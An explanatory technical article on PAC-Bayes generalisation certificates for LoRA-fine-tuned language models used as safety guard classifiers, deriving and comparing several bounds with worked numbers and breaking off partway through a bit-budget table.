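# Generalisation certificates for fine-tuned language models used as safety classifiers

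## What does a generalisation certificate say about a safety classifier?

A generalisation certificate is an upper bound on a trained classifier's error rate on new data from the same source as a labelled sample. The bound holds with a stated level of confidence, usually 95 per cent. Statistical learning theory offers many methods for calculating such bounds. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct") combine the classifier's error on the sample with a penalty for how much the sample influenced the choice of classifier. For modern neural networks, the older methods typically give an upper bound of 100 per cent, which is true of any classifier. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) obtained much lower bounds for language models used solely to judge whether text is safe, in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*.

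### Guard models and their policies

Companies that deploy chatbots often run a second, smaller model, called a guard model, guardrail or safety judge, to check what users type and what the chatbot answers. Meta built the original Llama Guard by fine-tuning (training further) a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on part of a set of 13,997 annotated prompts and responses (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023). Its output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" comes a line listing the categories of harm. Llama Guard 3 keeps this format. Its model card, Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, lists 14 categories, from violent crimes to abuse of a code interpreter, and explains that the probability of the first output token also serves as a score, which an operator can compare with a threshold. Qwen3Guard, a rival family of models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, has a third verdict,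 "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or is disputed.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model in a strict mode, which counts "controversial" text as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. On the Aegis prompt benchmark, strict mode has an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, with 100 as perfect) of 91.4 and loose mode 76.0. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, loose mode scores higher, with 81.3 against 68.8 for strict. Qwen3Guard's error rate can therefore be stated only for a particular policy's labels and a particular stream of text.

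An operator whose policy differs from the maker's can describe the new policy in the guard model's prompt, or fine-tune the model on examples labelled under it. Fine-tuning an existing guard model takes less data than starting afresh: Inan and colleagues needed only 20 per cent of the training data of ToxicChat, a moderation benchmark, for Llama Guard to do about as well as plain Llama 2 trained on all of it. The usual tool is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *LoRA*. The operator freezes each large weight matrix $W_0$ of the model, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and trains two thin matrices beside it:

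$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, rank 4 means 32,768 trained numbers in place of 16.8 million. The frozen model is the backbone and the trained part is the adapter. Training normally starts with $B$ at zero, so that the adapter at first changes nothing, and afterwards the operator can add $BA$ into $W_0$ and run the model at its old speed, as *BaLoRA* (2026), a paper on a Bayesian variant, notes. NVIDIA's own guard model, NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, is a Llama 3.1 model with LoRA tuning towards the company's 23-category taxonomy.

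At this point the operator has a classifier that nobody else has tested. Lamb and colleagues observe that people can't read everything deployed models write, so automated judges already decide whether to block, escalate or allow an output, without formal guarantees on how often they are wrong. Fine-tuning adds two reasons for wanting a certificate. Labelled safety data are scarce, so an operator would rather not set some aside purely for measurement. Lamb and colleagues also want to know which properties of a fine-tuned judge are associated with good generalisation, which a test score alone doesn't show.

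The scarcity argument is weaker for the makers of guard models than for their customers. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists training sets for released guard models that range from 10,500 examples for Google's ShieldGemma to 1.91 million for PolyGuard. A customer with a new policy might have only a few hundred hand-labelled cases, which is close to the size of the smallest dataset in the experiments of Lamb and colleagues (792 examples for training and certification together).

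### Risk, and why training error understates it

Write $x$ for a piece of text, $z$ for its correct label and $h$ for the classifier. A loss function $\ell$ scores each verdict. The simplest, 0–1 loss, is 0 when the verdict matches the label and 1 when it doesn't. The risk of $h$ is its average loss over the whole distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that the data come from, and the empirical risk is its average loss on a sample $S$ of $n$ examples:

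$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\ell(h(x),z)], \qquad \hat{R}_S(h) = \frac{\ell(h(x_1),z_1) + \cdots + \ell(h(x_n),z_n)}{n}.$$

With 0–1 loss, risk is the error rate. For a guard model that judges responses, $\mathcal{D}$ covers both the prompts users send and the answers one chatbot gives to them, so a different chatbot means a different $\mathcal{D}$. "Correct" means agreement with the dataset's labels. If the annotators misread the policy, a classifier that copies their misreading has low risk.

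Nobody can compute $R(h)$, because nobody has all of $\mathcal{D}$. The sample tells us about $R(h)$ only if we assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each one comes from $\mathcal{D}$ and no draw affects another. Real safety datasets meet this assumption only roughly. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) audited Aegis 2.0, a set of 33,416 labelled prompt–response pairs that Lamb and colleagues also use. One training file of 5,000 refusals repeats 3,363 unsafe prompts from elsewhere in the training data. Of the 1,964 test rows, 219 share a prompt with a training row, and for 34 of those the test and training labels differ. Rows like these aren't independent draws, and it isn't obvious how much harm they do.

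Even with a perfect i.i.d. sample, the error on the training data is the wrong number to report, because training selected the classifier for doing well on those examples. For instance, a thousand "classifiers" that ignore the text and flip a coin each have a risk of 0.5. If all of them are tested on ten labelled examples, there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one gets all ten right and so has an empirical risk of zero. Fine-tuning searches a far larger set of candidates, and does so much more effectively, so training error alone could in principle be no guide to the classifier's risk.

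To avoid underestimating a classifier's error, we can either measure it on examples that played no part in training, or measure it on the training examples and add a margin large enough to cover the effect of choosing the classifier to fit them. A PAC-Bayes certificate uses the second method.

### Reading a certificate

In symbols, a certificate is a quantity $B(h,S)$ that one can compute from the classifier and the sample, with the property that

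$$\Pr_{S \sim \mathcal{D}^n}\big[\,R(h) \le B(h,S)\,\big] \ge 1-\beta.$$

The small number $\beta$ is the allowed chance of failure. PAC-Bayes bounds are stronger because, with probability at least $1-\beta$, the inequality holds for every classifier under consideration at once. The operator can therefore choose $h$ after looking at $S$, using any training method, including fine-tuning.

Lamb and colleagues set $\beta = 0.05$ throughout. One of their certificates is for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard with LoRA-GT, a heavily compressed variant of LoRA. The sample has $n = 300{,}567$ examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of answers by a model called Alpaca-7B, each labelled safe or unsafe. The certificate is 0.169, which means that, with probability at least 95 per cent over the draw of the sample, this classifier misclassifies at most 16.9 per cent of new examples from the same source.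 It misclassified 16.2 per cent of 33,396 separate test examples, so the bound is 0.7 percentage points above the measured error.

This certificate is tight, but the classifier is fairly mediocre, since up to one in six of its verdicts may be wrong. The certificate limits how badly the operator can misjudge the error rate, but it does not lower that rate.

A generalisation certificate bounds a classifier's risk, which is an average over the source, so it does not cover any single input. A classifier with a risk of 0.169 could make almost no errors on insults yet misclassify most text about drug synthesis. A certificate for 0–1 loss also counts letting harmful text through and blocking harmless text as one error each, though the consequences are very different. Reducing one kind of error can greatly increase the other. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, in English tests, filtering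 both prompts and responses with Llama Guard 3 cut policy violations by 86 per cent but increased false refusals by 102 per cent.

The 95 per cent describes the procedure that produces the certificate. If someone repeatedly drew a fresh sample, fine-tuned again and computed a new certificate, in the long run at most one certificate in twenty would fall below the true risk of its classifier. For the one certificate actually in hand, the true risk is a fixed number that either exceeds 0.169 or doesn't. The 95 per cent is not the chance that a given verdict is right. If the ceiling of 0.169 holds, a verdict on a random new pair is right at least 83.1 per cent of the time, and that figure comes from the certificate, not from $\beta$.

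A certificate applies only to data from the same source as the training data. Alderete and colleagues trained safety classifiers of 400 million parameters that beat a prompted 8-billion-parameter model on data like their training data. But on harmless prompts that only look harmful, the small models flagged between 27 and 66 per cent as unsafe, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the large one. A certificate from the training data could have been valid for those classifiers without giving any sign of this problem.

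### Vacuous and informative certificates

If the loss is between 0 and 1, a certificate of 1 is vacuous because it's true of every classifier and can be stated without any data. Researchers usually describe their successes as "non-vacuous", which is a low bar because it only means the certificate is below 1.

If 70 per cent of the responses from a source are safe and 30 per cent are unsafe, a rule that labels every response "safe" errs 30 per cent of the time. A certificate of 0.45 for a fine-tuned guard model is non-vacuous, since it rules out a risk of, say, 0.6, but the model could still be worse than that rule. A certificate of 0.20 would rule this out. A certificate is informative if it lies below the risk of the best constant guess.

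On a yes-or-no question, always giving the more common answer is wrong at most half the time, so a certificate of 0.5 or above is uninformative whatever the mix of labels. Some published certificates are far above 0.5 but still count as non-vacuous because they are below 1. For the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard with LoRA-XS, a less compressed adapter than LoRA-GT, Lamb and colleagues report a certificate of 0.996 on Egida, their 792-example dataset of jailbreak attempts. The measured test error there is 0.143, so the classifier is probably decent.

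The mix of labels also affects how informative a certificate is. Benchmarks can be close to balanced. In the cleaned test split of Aegis 2.0 that Alderete and colleagues use, 52.8 per cent of prompts are unsafe, so the best constant guess is wrong 47.2 per cent of the time, and a certificate can be well below that. Live chatbot traffic presumably has a much smaller share of unsafe content. If only one response in twenty were unsafe, a guard model that never flagged anything would have a risk of 0.05, and a certificate of 0.169 from that traffic would be uninformative, however close it was to the true error.

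### Prior, posterior and KL divergence

The margin in a PAC-Bayes certificate has to grow with the amount of searching that went into the classifier, and the theory measures this with two probability distributions over classifiers. The operator fixes the prior $P$ before seeing the sample, and chooses the posterior $Q$ afterwards. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but $Q$ needn't follow from Bayes' rule, and $P$ needn't express anyone's beliefs. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$:

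$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_h Q(h)\,\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}.$$

With the natural logarithm its unit is the nat; one bit is 0.69 nats.

Suppose there are only two candidates, the guard model as downloaded and the same model with an adapter that makes it stricter about medical advice. The operator gives each a prior weight of one half. If the data then lead the operator to put all the weight on the adapted model, the KL divergence is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. Putting 90 per cent on the adapted model and 10 per cent on the original gives 0.37 nats, and leaving the weights at one half each gives zero. If the prior weights are instead 99 per cent on the original and 1 per cent on the adapted model, the divergence is 0.01 nats when the operator settles on the original, but $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, when the operator settles on the adapted model, because the prior gave it so little weight.

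The 5 per cent chance of failure, $\beta$, covers all the candidates together, and the prior divides it among them. A candidate with a tiny prior weight gets a tiny share, so its bound must hold with near certainty, which requires a wider margin. More data narrow that margin. For the thousand coin-flippers with equal prior weights, the penalty for picking one is $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats. Spread over ten examples, that is 0.69 nats per example, which is far too much for a useful ceiling. Over 300,567 examples, it is about 0.00002 nats per example.

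Lamb and colleagues put the whole posterior on the single classifier that the operator will deploy, so their KL divergence depends only on the prior weight of that classifier. They also treat the backbone as part of the fixed setting, so only the adapter adds to the divergence, however much the guard model learnt before the operator's sample was drawn. This requires the prior and the backbone to be independent of the sample. A poor prior makes the certificate higher, but the certificate is still valid.

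## Which PAC-Bayes bounds are used, and how much do they differ?

Every PAC-Bayes bound computes a certificate from the empirical risk, the KL divergence, the sample size $n$ and the allowed chance of failure $\beta$. The bounds differ in how they combine these quantities. For guard models, the choice of formula usually changes the certificate by a few percentage points, and the KL divergence has a much larger effect.

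We compare the bounds for a hypothetical guard model fine-tuned on 792 examples, the size of Egida, with an empirical risk of 0.15 and $\beta = 0.05$. We assume a KL divergence of 64 nats, which is about right for a very heavily compressed adapter.

### One classifier, fixed in advance

Suppose first that someone fixed $h$ before drawing the sample. Its losses on the sample are then $n$ independent numbers between 0 and 1 with mean $R(h)$, and the only danger is that their average happens to fall well below that mean. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits an exponential average of the gap. For any $t>0$,

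$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[e^{tn(R(h)-\hat R_S(h))}\big]\le e^{nt^2/8}.$$

Markov's inequality states that a non-negative random quantity exceeds $a$ times its mean with probability at most $1/a$. Applied to the exponential above, it gives

$$\Pr\big[R(h)-\hat R_S(h)>s\big]\le e^{nt^2/8-nts}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=4s$, where it equals $e^{-2ns^2}$. Setting this equal to $\beta$ and solving for $s$ gives, with probability at least $1-\beta$,

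$$R(h)\le \hat R_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2n}}.$$

In the example, this is 0.193.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for losses that vary as much as a fair coin, with a variance of 0.25. A classifier that errs 15 per cent of the time has losses with a variance of only 0.13. The Chernoff bound makes use of this. It measures the gap with the binary KL divergence, which is the KL divergence between two biased coins:

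$$\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)=q\,\big(\ln q-\ln p\big)+(1-q)\,\big(\ln(1-q)-\ln(1-p)\big).$$

The proof follows the same route, but with the exact exponential average in place of Hoeffding's estimate. Under 0–1 loss the number of errors has a binomial distribution, so for any $\alpha>0$

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[e^{-\alpha n\hat R_S(h)}\big]=\big(1-R(h)(1-e^{-\alpha})\big)^n.$$

Markov's inequality with the best $\alpha$ shows that the empirical risk falls to $q$ or lower, for $q$ below $R(h)$, with probability at most $e^{-n\,\mathrm{kl}(q\|R(h))}$. So, with probability at least $1-\beta$, either the empirical risk is no lower than the true risk or

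$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_S(h)\,\|\,R(h)\big)\le\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{n}.$$

The certificate is the largest $p$ that satisfies the inequality in place of $R(h)$. Finding it is called kl inversion. It has no closed formula, but $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)$ increases as $p$ moves above $q$, so a computer can find the answer by bisection in a fraction of a second. In the example, the certificate is 0.183, a percentage point lower than the Hoeffding bound. An operator with a held-out test set would use bounds of this kind.

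### A weighted union bound over many classifiers

Fine-tuning chooses $h$ by looking at the sample, so neither bound applies to the result. The remedy, as before, is to let the prior divide the chance of failure among the candidates. If candidate $h$ may fail with probability $P(h)\beta$, then the chance that any candidate at all fails is at most

$$\sum_h P(h)\,\beta\le\beta.$$

This is a weighted union bound, and it works for any finite or countable set of classifiers. In the formulas, $P(h)\beta$ takes the place of $\beta$. With probability at least $1-\beta$, for every $h$ whose risk exceeds its empirical risk,

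$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_S(h)\,\|\,R(h)\big)\le\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\beta}{n}.$$

Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, call this the Chernoff Occam bound. The name alludes to Occam's razor, since a prior normally gives simpler classifiers more weight. With $\ln(1/P(h))=64$, the certificate in the example is 0.331. This is about 15 percentage points higher than the 0.183 for a classifier fixed in advance, because the bound has to account for the search. The same substitution in Hoeffding's bound gives 0.356.

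With 0–1 loss, skipping the exponential step and computing the binomial probabilities directly tightens the bound slightly further. The certificate is the largest error rate $p$ at which the classifier would have probability at least $P(h)\beta$ of making no more errors than it did. For 119 errors in 792 examples, that is 0.327. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2025) applies the same union bound to classifiers that one can rebuild from a few training examples and a short message.

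An operator normally deploys one classifier, so the Occam bound alone is a complete certificate. PAC-Bayes bounds extend it to posteriors that spread their weight over many classifiers, including uncountably many.

### The PAC-Bayes proof

For a posterior $Q$, let $R(Q)$ be the average of $R(h)$ over $h$ drawn from $Q$, and let $\hat R_S(Q)$ be the corresponding average of the empirical risk. Foong and colleagues present a general proof, due in this form to Germain and colleagues, that covers most of the well-known bounds. The proof works with any jointly convex function $\Delta(q,p)$, such as $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)$, as the measure of the gap between the two risks.

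A convex function of an average is at most the average of the function (Jensen's inequality), so

$$n\Delta\big(\hat R_S(Q),R(Q)\big)\le\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\big[\varphi(h)\big],\qquad \varphi(h)=n\Delta\big(\hat R_S(h),R(h)\big).$$

The average on the right is over $Q$, which depends on the sample in ways that nobody can control. The next step, the change of measure, replaces it with an average over the prior. For a countable set of classifiers the argument takes one line:

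$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\varphi]-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\sum_h Q(h)\ln\frac{P(h)\,e^{\varphi(h)}}{Q(h)}\le\ln\sum_h P(h)\,e^{\varphi(h)}=\ln\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[e^{\varphi}\big].$$

The inequality is Jensen's again, this time applied to the logarithm, which is concave. The KL divergence enters the bound at this step, to account for averaging over $P$ when the classifier was drawn from $Q$.

The quantity $\mathbb{E}_P[e^\varphi]$ still depends on the sample, but no longer on $Q$. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least $1-\beta$, it is at most $1/\beta$ times its mean over samples. This single event therefore covers all posteriors, including any the operator chose after seeing the data.

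It remains to bound that mean. Because the prior doesn't depend on the sample, we can swap the order of the two averages and consider one fixed classifier at a time. (If somebody had tuned the prior on the same data, the swap would be invalid and the proof would collapse here.) For a fixed classifier the number of errors is binomial, and a lemma by Andreas Maurer extends the argument to all losses between 0 and 1. The mean is at most

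$$\mathcal{I}_\Delta(n)=\sup_{r\in[0,1]}\sum_{k=0}^n\binom nk r^k(1-r)^{n-k}e^{n\Delta(k/n,\,r)},$$

which one can compute without knowing anything about the data. Putting the steps together, with probability at least $1-\beta$, for all $Q$,

$$\Delta\big(\hat R_S(Q),R(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{\mathcal{I}_\Delta(n)}{\beta}}{n}.$$

### The binary-kl bound and its simplifications

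Choosing $\Delta=\mathrm{kl}$ gives the bound of John Langford and Matthias Seeger, in the version that Maurer sharpened:

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_S(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big)\le c,\qquad c=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{\xi(n)}{\beta}}{n}.$$

Here $\xi(n)$ is an upper bound on $\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{kl}}(n)$. Many papers use $2\sqrt n$. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023) note in *More PAC-Bayes bounds* that the smaller $2+\sqrt{2n}$ is also valid, and Lamb and colleagues use it. With this smaller value, $\xi(n)$ is 41.8 for 792 examples, so the numerator is $64+6.73=70.73$ nats and $c=0.0893$. Inverting the kl gives a certificate of 0.336.

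This bound has drawbacks for uses beyond computing a certificate. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues explain that it does not express the risk as an explicit function of the empirical risk and the KL divergence, and that it isn't convex in the posterior, which makes it awkward to minimise. Most of the other bounds in use come from replacing kl with a simpler, smaller expression, which can only raise the certificate.

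Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)\ge2(p-q)^2$, gives the bound of David McAllester, who proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds:

$$R(Q)\le\hat R_S(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{c}{2}}.$$

The bound in the example is 0.361. An early version that Alquier quotes has larger constants and would give 0.391, so two decades of work on the constants have lowered the bound by three percentage points in this example.

Another simplification uses $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)\ge(p-q)^2/(2p)$, valid for $q<p$. The bound of Niklas Thiemann and co-authors comes from this, with a free parameter $\lambda$ that one may tune on the sample:

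$$R(Q)\le\inf_{0<\lambda<2}\left\{\frac{\hat R_S(Q)}{1-\lambda/2}+\frac{c}{\lambda(1-\lambda/2)}\right\}.$$

Omar Rivasplata and co-authors instead solved the quadratic inequality directly:

$$R(Q)\le\hat R_S(Q)+c+\sqrt{2\hat R_S(Q)\,c+c^2}.$$

The two bounds have different formulas but give the same value when $\lambda$ is optimal, because both are exact solutions of the same inequality. In the example, that value is 0.426. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues improved on both bounds by proving that the $c^2$ under the square root is unnecessary, which lowers the value in the example to 0.403.

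### Catoni's bound and the choice of λ

Olivier Catoni's bound uses a different $\Delta$, built so that the awkward factor $\mathcal{I}_\Delta(n)$ disappears. For a fixed $\alpha>0$, let

$$\Delta_\alpha(q,p)=-\ln\big(1-p(1-e^{-\alpha})\big)-\alpha q.$$

By the binomial formula given earlier, the average of $e^{n\Delta_\alpha}$ for a fixed classifier is exactly 1, so $\ln\mathcal{I}_\Delta(n)=0$. Writing $\alpha=\lambda/n$ and solving for the risk gives

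$$R(Q)\le\frac{1}{1-e^{-\lambda/n}}\left[1-\exp\left(-\frac{\lambda\hat R_S(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\beta}{n}\right)\right].$$

One has to choose $\lambda$ before seeing the sample, and the certificate is sensitive to that choice. In the example, $\lambda=n$ happens to be a very good choice and gives a certificate of 0.331, while $\lambda=5n$ gives 0.570 and $\lambda=n/10$ gives 0.996.

It's tempting to compute the bound for many values of $\lambda$ and report the lowest result. The theorem doesn't permit this. For each $\lambda$ there is a set of unlucky samples, with total probability at most 5 per cent, on which the bound fails, and different values of $\lambda$ have different unlucky sets. Someone who picks $\lambda$ afterwards is exposed to all of these sets together, and nothing in the theorem keeps their combined probability at 5 per cent. Foong and colleagues call this kind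 of tuning "illegal". (The Chernoff bound for a single classifier escapes the problem because that classifier's risk is one fixed number, so the best $\alpha$ is fixed too.)

One legal way round it is to list $K$ values of $\lambda$ in advance and apply a union bound to them. Alquier shows that this adds $\ln K$ to the KL divergence. The generalised Catoni bound of Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues avoids the list altogether:

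$$R(Q)\le\inf_{\lambda>0}\left\{\frac{1}{1-e^{-\lambda/n}}\left[1-\exp\left(-\frac{\lambda\hat R_S(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{\xi(n)}\beta}{n}\right)\right]\right\}.$$

The infimum over $\lambda$ is now inside the theorem, so the bound holds for all values of $\lambda$ at once, except on one low-probability set of samples. One can therefore use the data to choose the best $\lambda$ with no penalty beyond the $\ln\xi(n)$ already in the formula. For 792 examples this term is 3.7 nats, as much as choosing from a fixed list of 42 values would add.

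The reason it works is that the generalised bound is the binary-kl bound in another form. For $p\ge q$, the binary KL divergence is the largest value that Catoni's $\Delta_\alpha$ can take:

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)=\sup_{\alpha>0}\Big\{-\alpha q-\ln\big(1-p(1-e^{-\alpha})\big)\Big\}.$$

So $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)\le c$ holds exactly when the expression in braces is at most $c$ for every $\alpha$. Rearranging, this means

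$$p\le\frac{1-e^{-\alpha q-c}}{1-e^{-\alpha}}\quad\text{for every }\alpha>0.$$

The largest $p$ that passes all of these tests is the lowest of the right-hand sides. This is the generalised Catoni bound with $\alpha=\lambda/n$, and kl inversion gives the same value. In the example, the best $\lambda$ is about 836, and both methods give a certificate of 0.336.

Lamb and colleagues chose the generalised Catoni bound for their guard models and note that earlier compression-based work on language models had not used it. They also state that it is equivalent to kl inversion. Their certificates are therefore no lower than those the older Langford–Seeger–Maurer bound would have given with the same $\xi(n)$. The improvement is over earlier papers that used looser formulas.

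### How much the choice matters

The table gives the certificate for an empirical risk of 0.15, a KL divergence of 64 nats and $\beta=0.05$, at the sizes of Egida and BeaverTails. The two Occam bounds are there for comparison.

| Bound | $n=792$ | $n=300{,}567$ |
|---|---|---|
| Occam, Chernoff form | 0.331 | 0.1576 |
| Binary kl; generalised Catoni | 0.336 | 0.1580 |
| Occam, Hoeffding form | 0.356 | 0.1606 |
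| McAllester | 0.361 | 0.1611 |
| Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, square-root form | 0.403 | 0.1588 |
| Thiemann; Rivasplata | 0.426 | 0.1588 |

With 792 examples, a poor choice of bound can loosen the certificate by up to nine percentage points. The bounds in the table differ by less than half a point once there are 300,567 examples, so the choice then makes little practical difference.

Lamb and colleagues compared the bounds on their own guard models. On average, McAllester's bound and the Hoeffding form of the Occam bound were about 0.015 above the generalised Catoni bound, and the Thiemann and Rivasplata bounds were about 0.069 above it.

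This ranking is the reverse of what some earlier experiments found. Alquier describes tests by María Pérez-Ortiz and co-authors, who trained neural networks on image datasets including MNIST (handwritten digits) and consistently found Thiemann's bound the tightest of those tested. The table also shows McAllester's bound as tighter than Thiemann's for the small sample and looser for the large one. Both bounds replace $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)$ with a multiple of $(p-q)^2$. The multiple is 2 for McAllester and $1/(2p)$ for Thiemann and Rivasplata. These are equal at $p=1/4$, so McAllester's bound is the tighter of the two only when the certificates are above 0.25. The MNIST certificates went down to 0.028, whereas many of the guard-model certificates are presumably well above 0.25, given the small datasets and less compressed adapters in the comparison.

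Lamb and colleagues give a different explanation, that the looser bounds have a penalty that scales as $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/n}$. This is incomplete, because the penalty in the binary-kl bound scales in the same way unless the empirical risk $q$ is close to zero. For small $c$, that penalty is roughly $\sqrt{2q(1-q)c}$. At $q=0$, all the bounds derived from kl except McAllester's shrink in proportion to $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors, which is faster than $1/\sqrt n$. The bounds for fine-tuned guard models with error rates of 10 or 15 per cent don't shrink this fast.

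The form of the bound has a larger effect when the bound is also the training objective. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with each of several bounds as the objective. The final certificate was 0.169 with the binary-kl bound, 0.209 with Rivasplata's, 0.212 with Thiemann's and 0.237 with McAllester's. A looser bound penalises moving away from the prior too heavily, so training produced a posterior that stayed too close to it. The KL divergence per example was 0.027 under McAllester's objective and 0.046 under the binary-kl one. Lamb and colleagues fine-tune their guard models with the ordinary loss and compute the bound afterwards, so the choice of bound does not affect the classifier.

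Foong and colleagues proved that no convex $\Delta$ can do much better than kl. For given values of the empirical risk and the KL divergence, none gives a lower certificate than the binary-kl bound without its $\ln\xi(n)$ term. In the example this limit is 0.331, half a percentage point below the bound that Lamb and colleagues use. Langford asked in 2002 whether the bound without $\ln\xi(n)$ is valid for all posteriors, and the problem is still open.

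The same researchers also tested very small samples, where the extra term matters more. They generated simple one-dimensional classification problems with 30 or 60 examples each and trained a neural network to find the best $\Delta$. The bound with the learned $\Delta$ was almost exactly as tight as a Catoni bound with a fixed $\lambda$ tuned on thousands of similar problems. The binary-kl bound, which has nothing to tune, was the loosest PAC-Bayes bound in that comparison. But a fixed $\lambda$ suits only a narrow range of problems. In a test that mixed cases with KL divergences of 1 and 50 nats, the binary-kl bound was better on average than the Catoni bound with any single $\lambda$.

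The size of the KL divergence matters far more than any of this. If it were 640 nats instead of 64 and nothing else changed, the generalised Catoni certificate would rise from 0.336 to 0.755. McAllester's would be 0.789, and the Thiemann and Rivasplata formulas would give 1.92, which is vacuous. The binary-kl bound stays below 1 whenever the empirical risk is below 1, because $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. A huge KL divergence gives a bound of about 0.99999, which a table prints as 1.000. A non-vacuous result is therefore even less of an achievement with this bound than with the others.

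### Random classifiers and deployed ones

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to $R(Q)$, the average risk of a classifier drawn at random from the posterior $Q$. A Gibbs classifier, which draws a fresh $h$ from $Q$ for every input, has exactly this risk. A Gibbs guard model would hold a distribution over adapters and pick one at random for each message, so it could allow a message once and block the same message later.

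One way to get from $R(Q)$ to something more usable is to average the predictions of all the classifiers in the posterior. If the loss is convex in the prediction, as squared error is, the averaged predictor has a risk no higher than $R(Q)$, by Jensen's inequality. This argument doesn't cover 0–1 loss, which isn't convex. Another way is to draw one classifier, $\tilde h$, and keep it. Alquier proves a bound for this case too, in which the logarithm of $Q(\tilde h)/P(\tilde h)$ replaces the KL divergence. The 95 per cent confidence then covers the randomness in both the sample and the choice of classifier.

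A certificate for a spread-out posterior can take a long time to compute, because estimating $\hat R_S(Q)$ requires drawing many classifiers and testing each one. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues used 150,000 random draws for their MNIST network, which has only four layers with weights, and each full run took about 110 hours on one graphics processor, mostly for this step. A guard model with 8 billion parameters would take much longer. Lamb and colleagues also object that sampling at deployment adds delay and computation to every verdict.

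They avoid both costs with a point mass, the posterior that has all its weight on the deployed classifier $h$. Then $R(Q)$ is just $R(h)$, the certificate applies directly to the deployed model, and one pass over the sample gives the empirical risk. All the terms in the KL divergence vanish except the one for $h$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=1\cdot\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}=\ln\frac1{P(h)}.$$

With this substitution, the binary-kl bound is the Chernoff Occam bound plus an unnecessary $\ln\xi(n)$. Foong and colleagues make the same comparison. For a deployed classifier, PAC-Bayes therefore gives a slightly worse bound than the union bound does (0.336 against 0.331 in the example), but the difference hardly affects any conclusion about guard models. The advantage of PAC-Bayes for an operator is that the same theorem also covers random classifiers.

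A point mass can also give a looser certificate than a posterior spread over several adapters. Suppose the prior spreads its weight equally over $e^{64}$ adapters, and a thousand of them have an empirical risk of 0.15. A point mass on one of the thousand has a KL divergence of 64 nats. Spreading the posterior evenly over all thousand reduces the divergence to $64-\ln1000=57.1$ nats and the certificate from 0.336 to 0.326. For ordinary neural networks the reduction can be decisive, because training often ends in a region where small changes to the weights leave the error rate almost unchanged, and the posterior can spread over that region. Lamb and colleagues accept that optimised random posteriors might give tighter certificates, but they did not test any.

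The point mass also limits which priors can be used. The usual prior for neural networks is a Gaussian distribution over the weights. A Gaussian gives any exact setting of the weights probability zero, so $\ln(1/P(h))$ is infinite and the certificate is vacuous however much data there is. Certifying a single deployed classifier this way requires restricting the adapter to a countable set of possible values and giving the chosen one a prior probability above zero.

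## Why are certificates for fine-tuned language models usually vacuous?

Certificates are usually vacuous because an ordinary fine-tuned adapter contains far more information than a labelled sample of realistic size can support. Even the shortest LoRA file that Lamb and colleagues list is hundreds of times too long to certify a gap of five percentage points on BeaverTails. An operator can calculate the maximum length before training, from the sample size and the gap they will accept.

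### The bit budget

Saving adapters as computer files is an easy way to get the countable set that a point mass needs. The operator rounds the adapter's weights, saves them in a file of $|h|$ bits, and gives that file a prior weight of $2^{-|h|}$, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for every bit. Each file must also record its own length, which takes a few more bits, so that the prior weights of all files add up to no more than 1. The KL divergence is then $|h|\ln 2$ nats.

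With this prior, the Hoeffding form of the Occam bound puts the certificate above the empirical risk by

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{|h|\ln 2+\ln(1/\beta)}{2n}}.$$

Solving for the length gives

$$|h|=\frac{2n\varepsilon^2-\ln(1/\beta)}{\ln 2}\approx\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{\ln 2}.$$

The term dropped at the end is only about 4 bits when $\beta=0.05$. The table gives the approximate budget for the four datasets that Lamb and colleagues use.

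| Dataset | Examples | Gap of 0.05 | Gap of 0.10 | Gap of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 6 bits | 23 bits | 91 bits |
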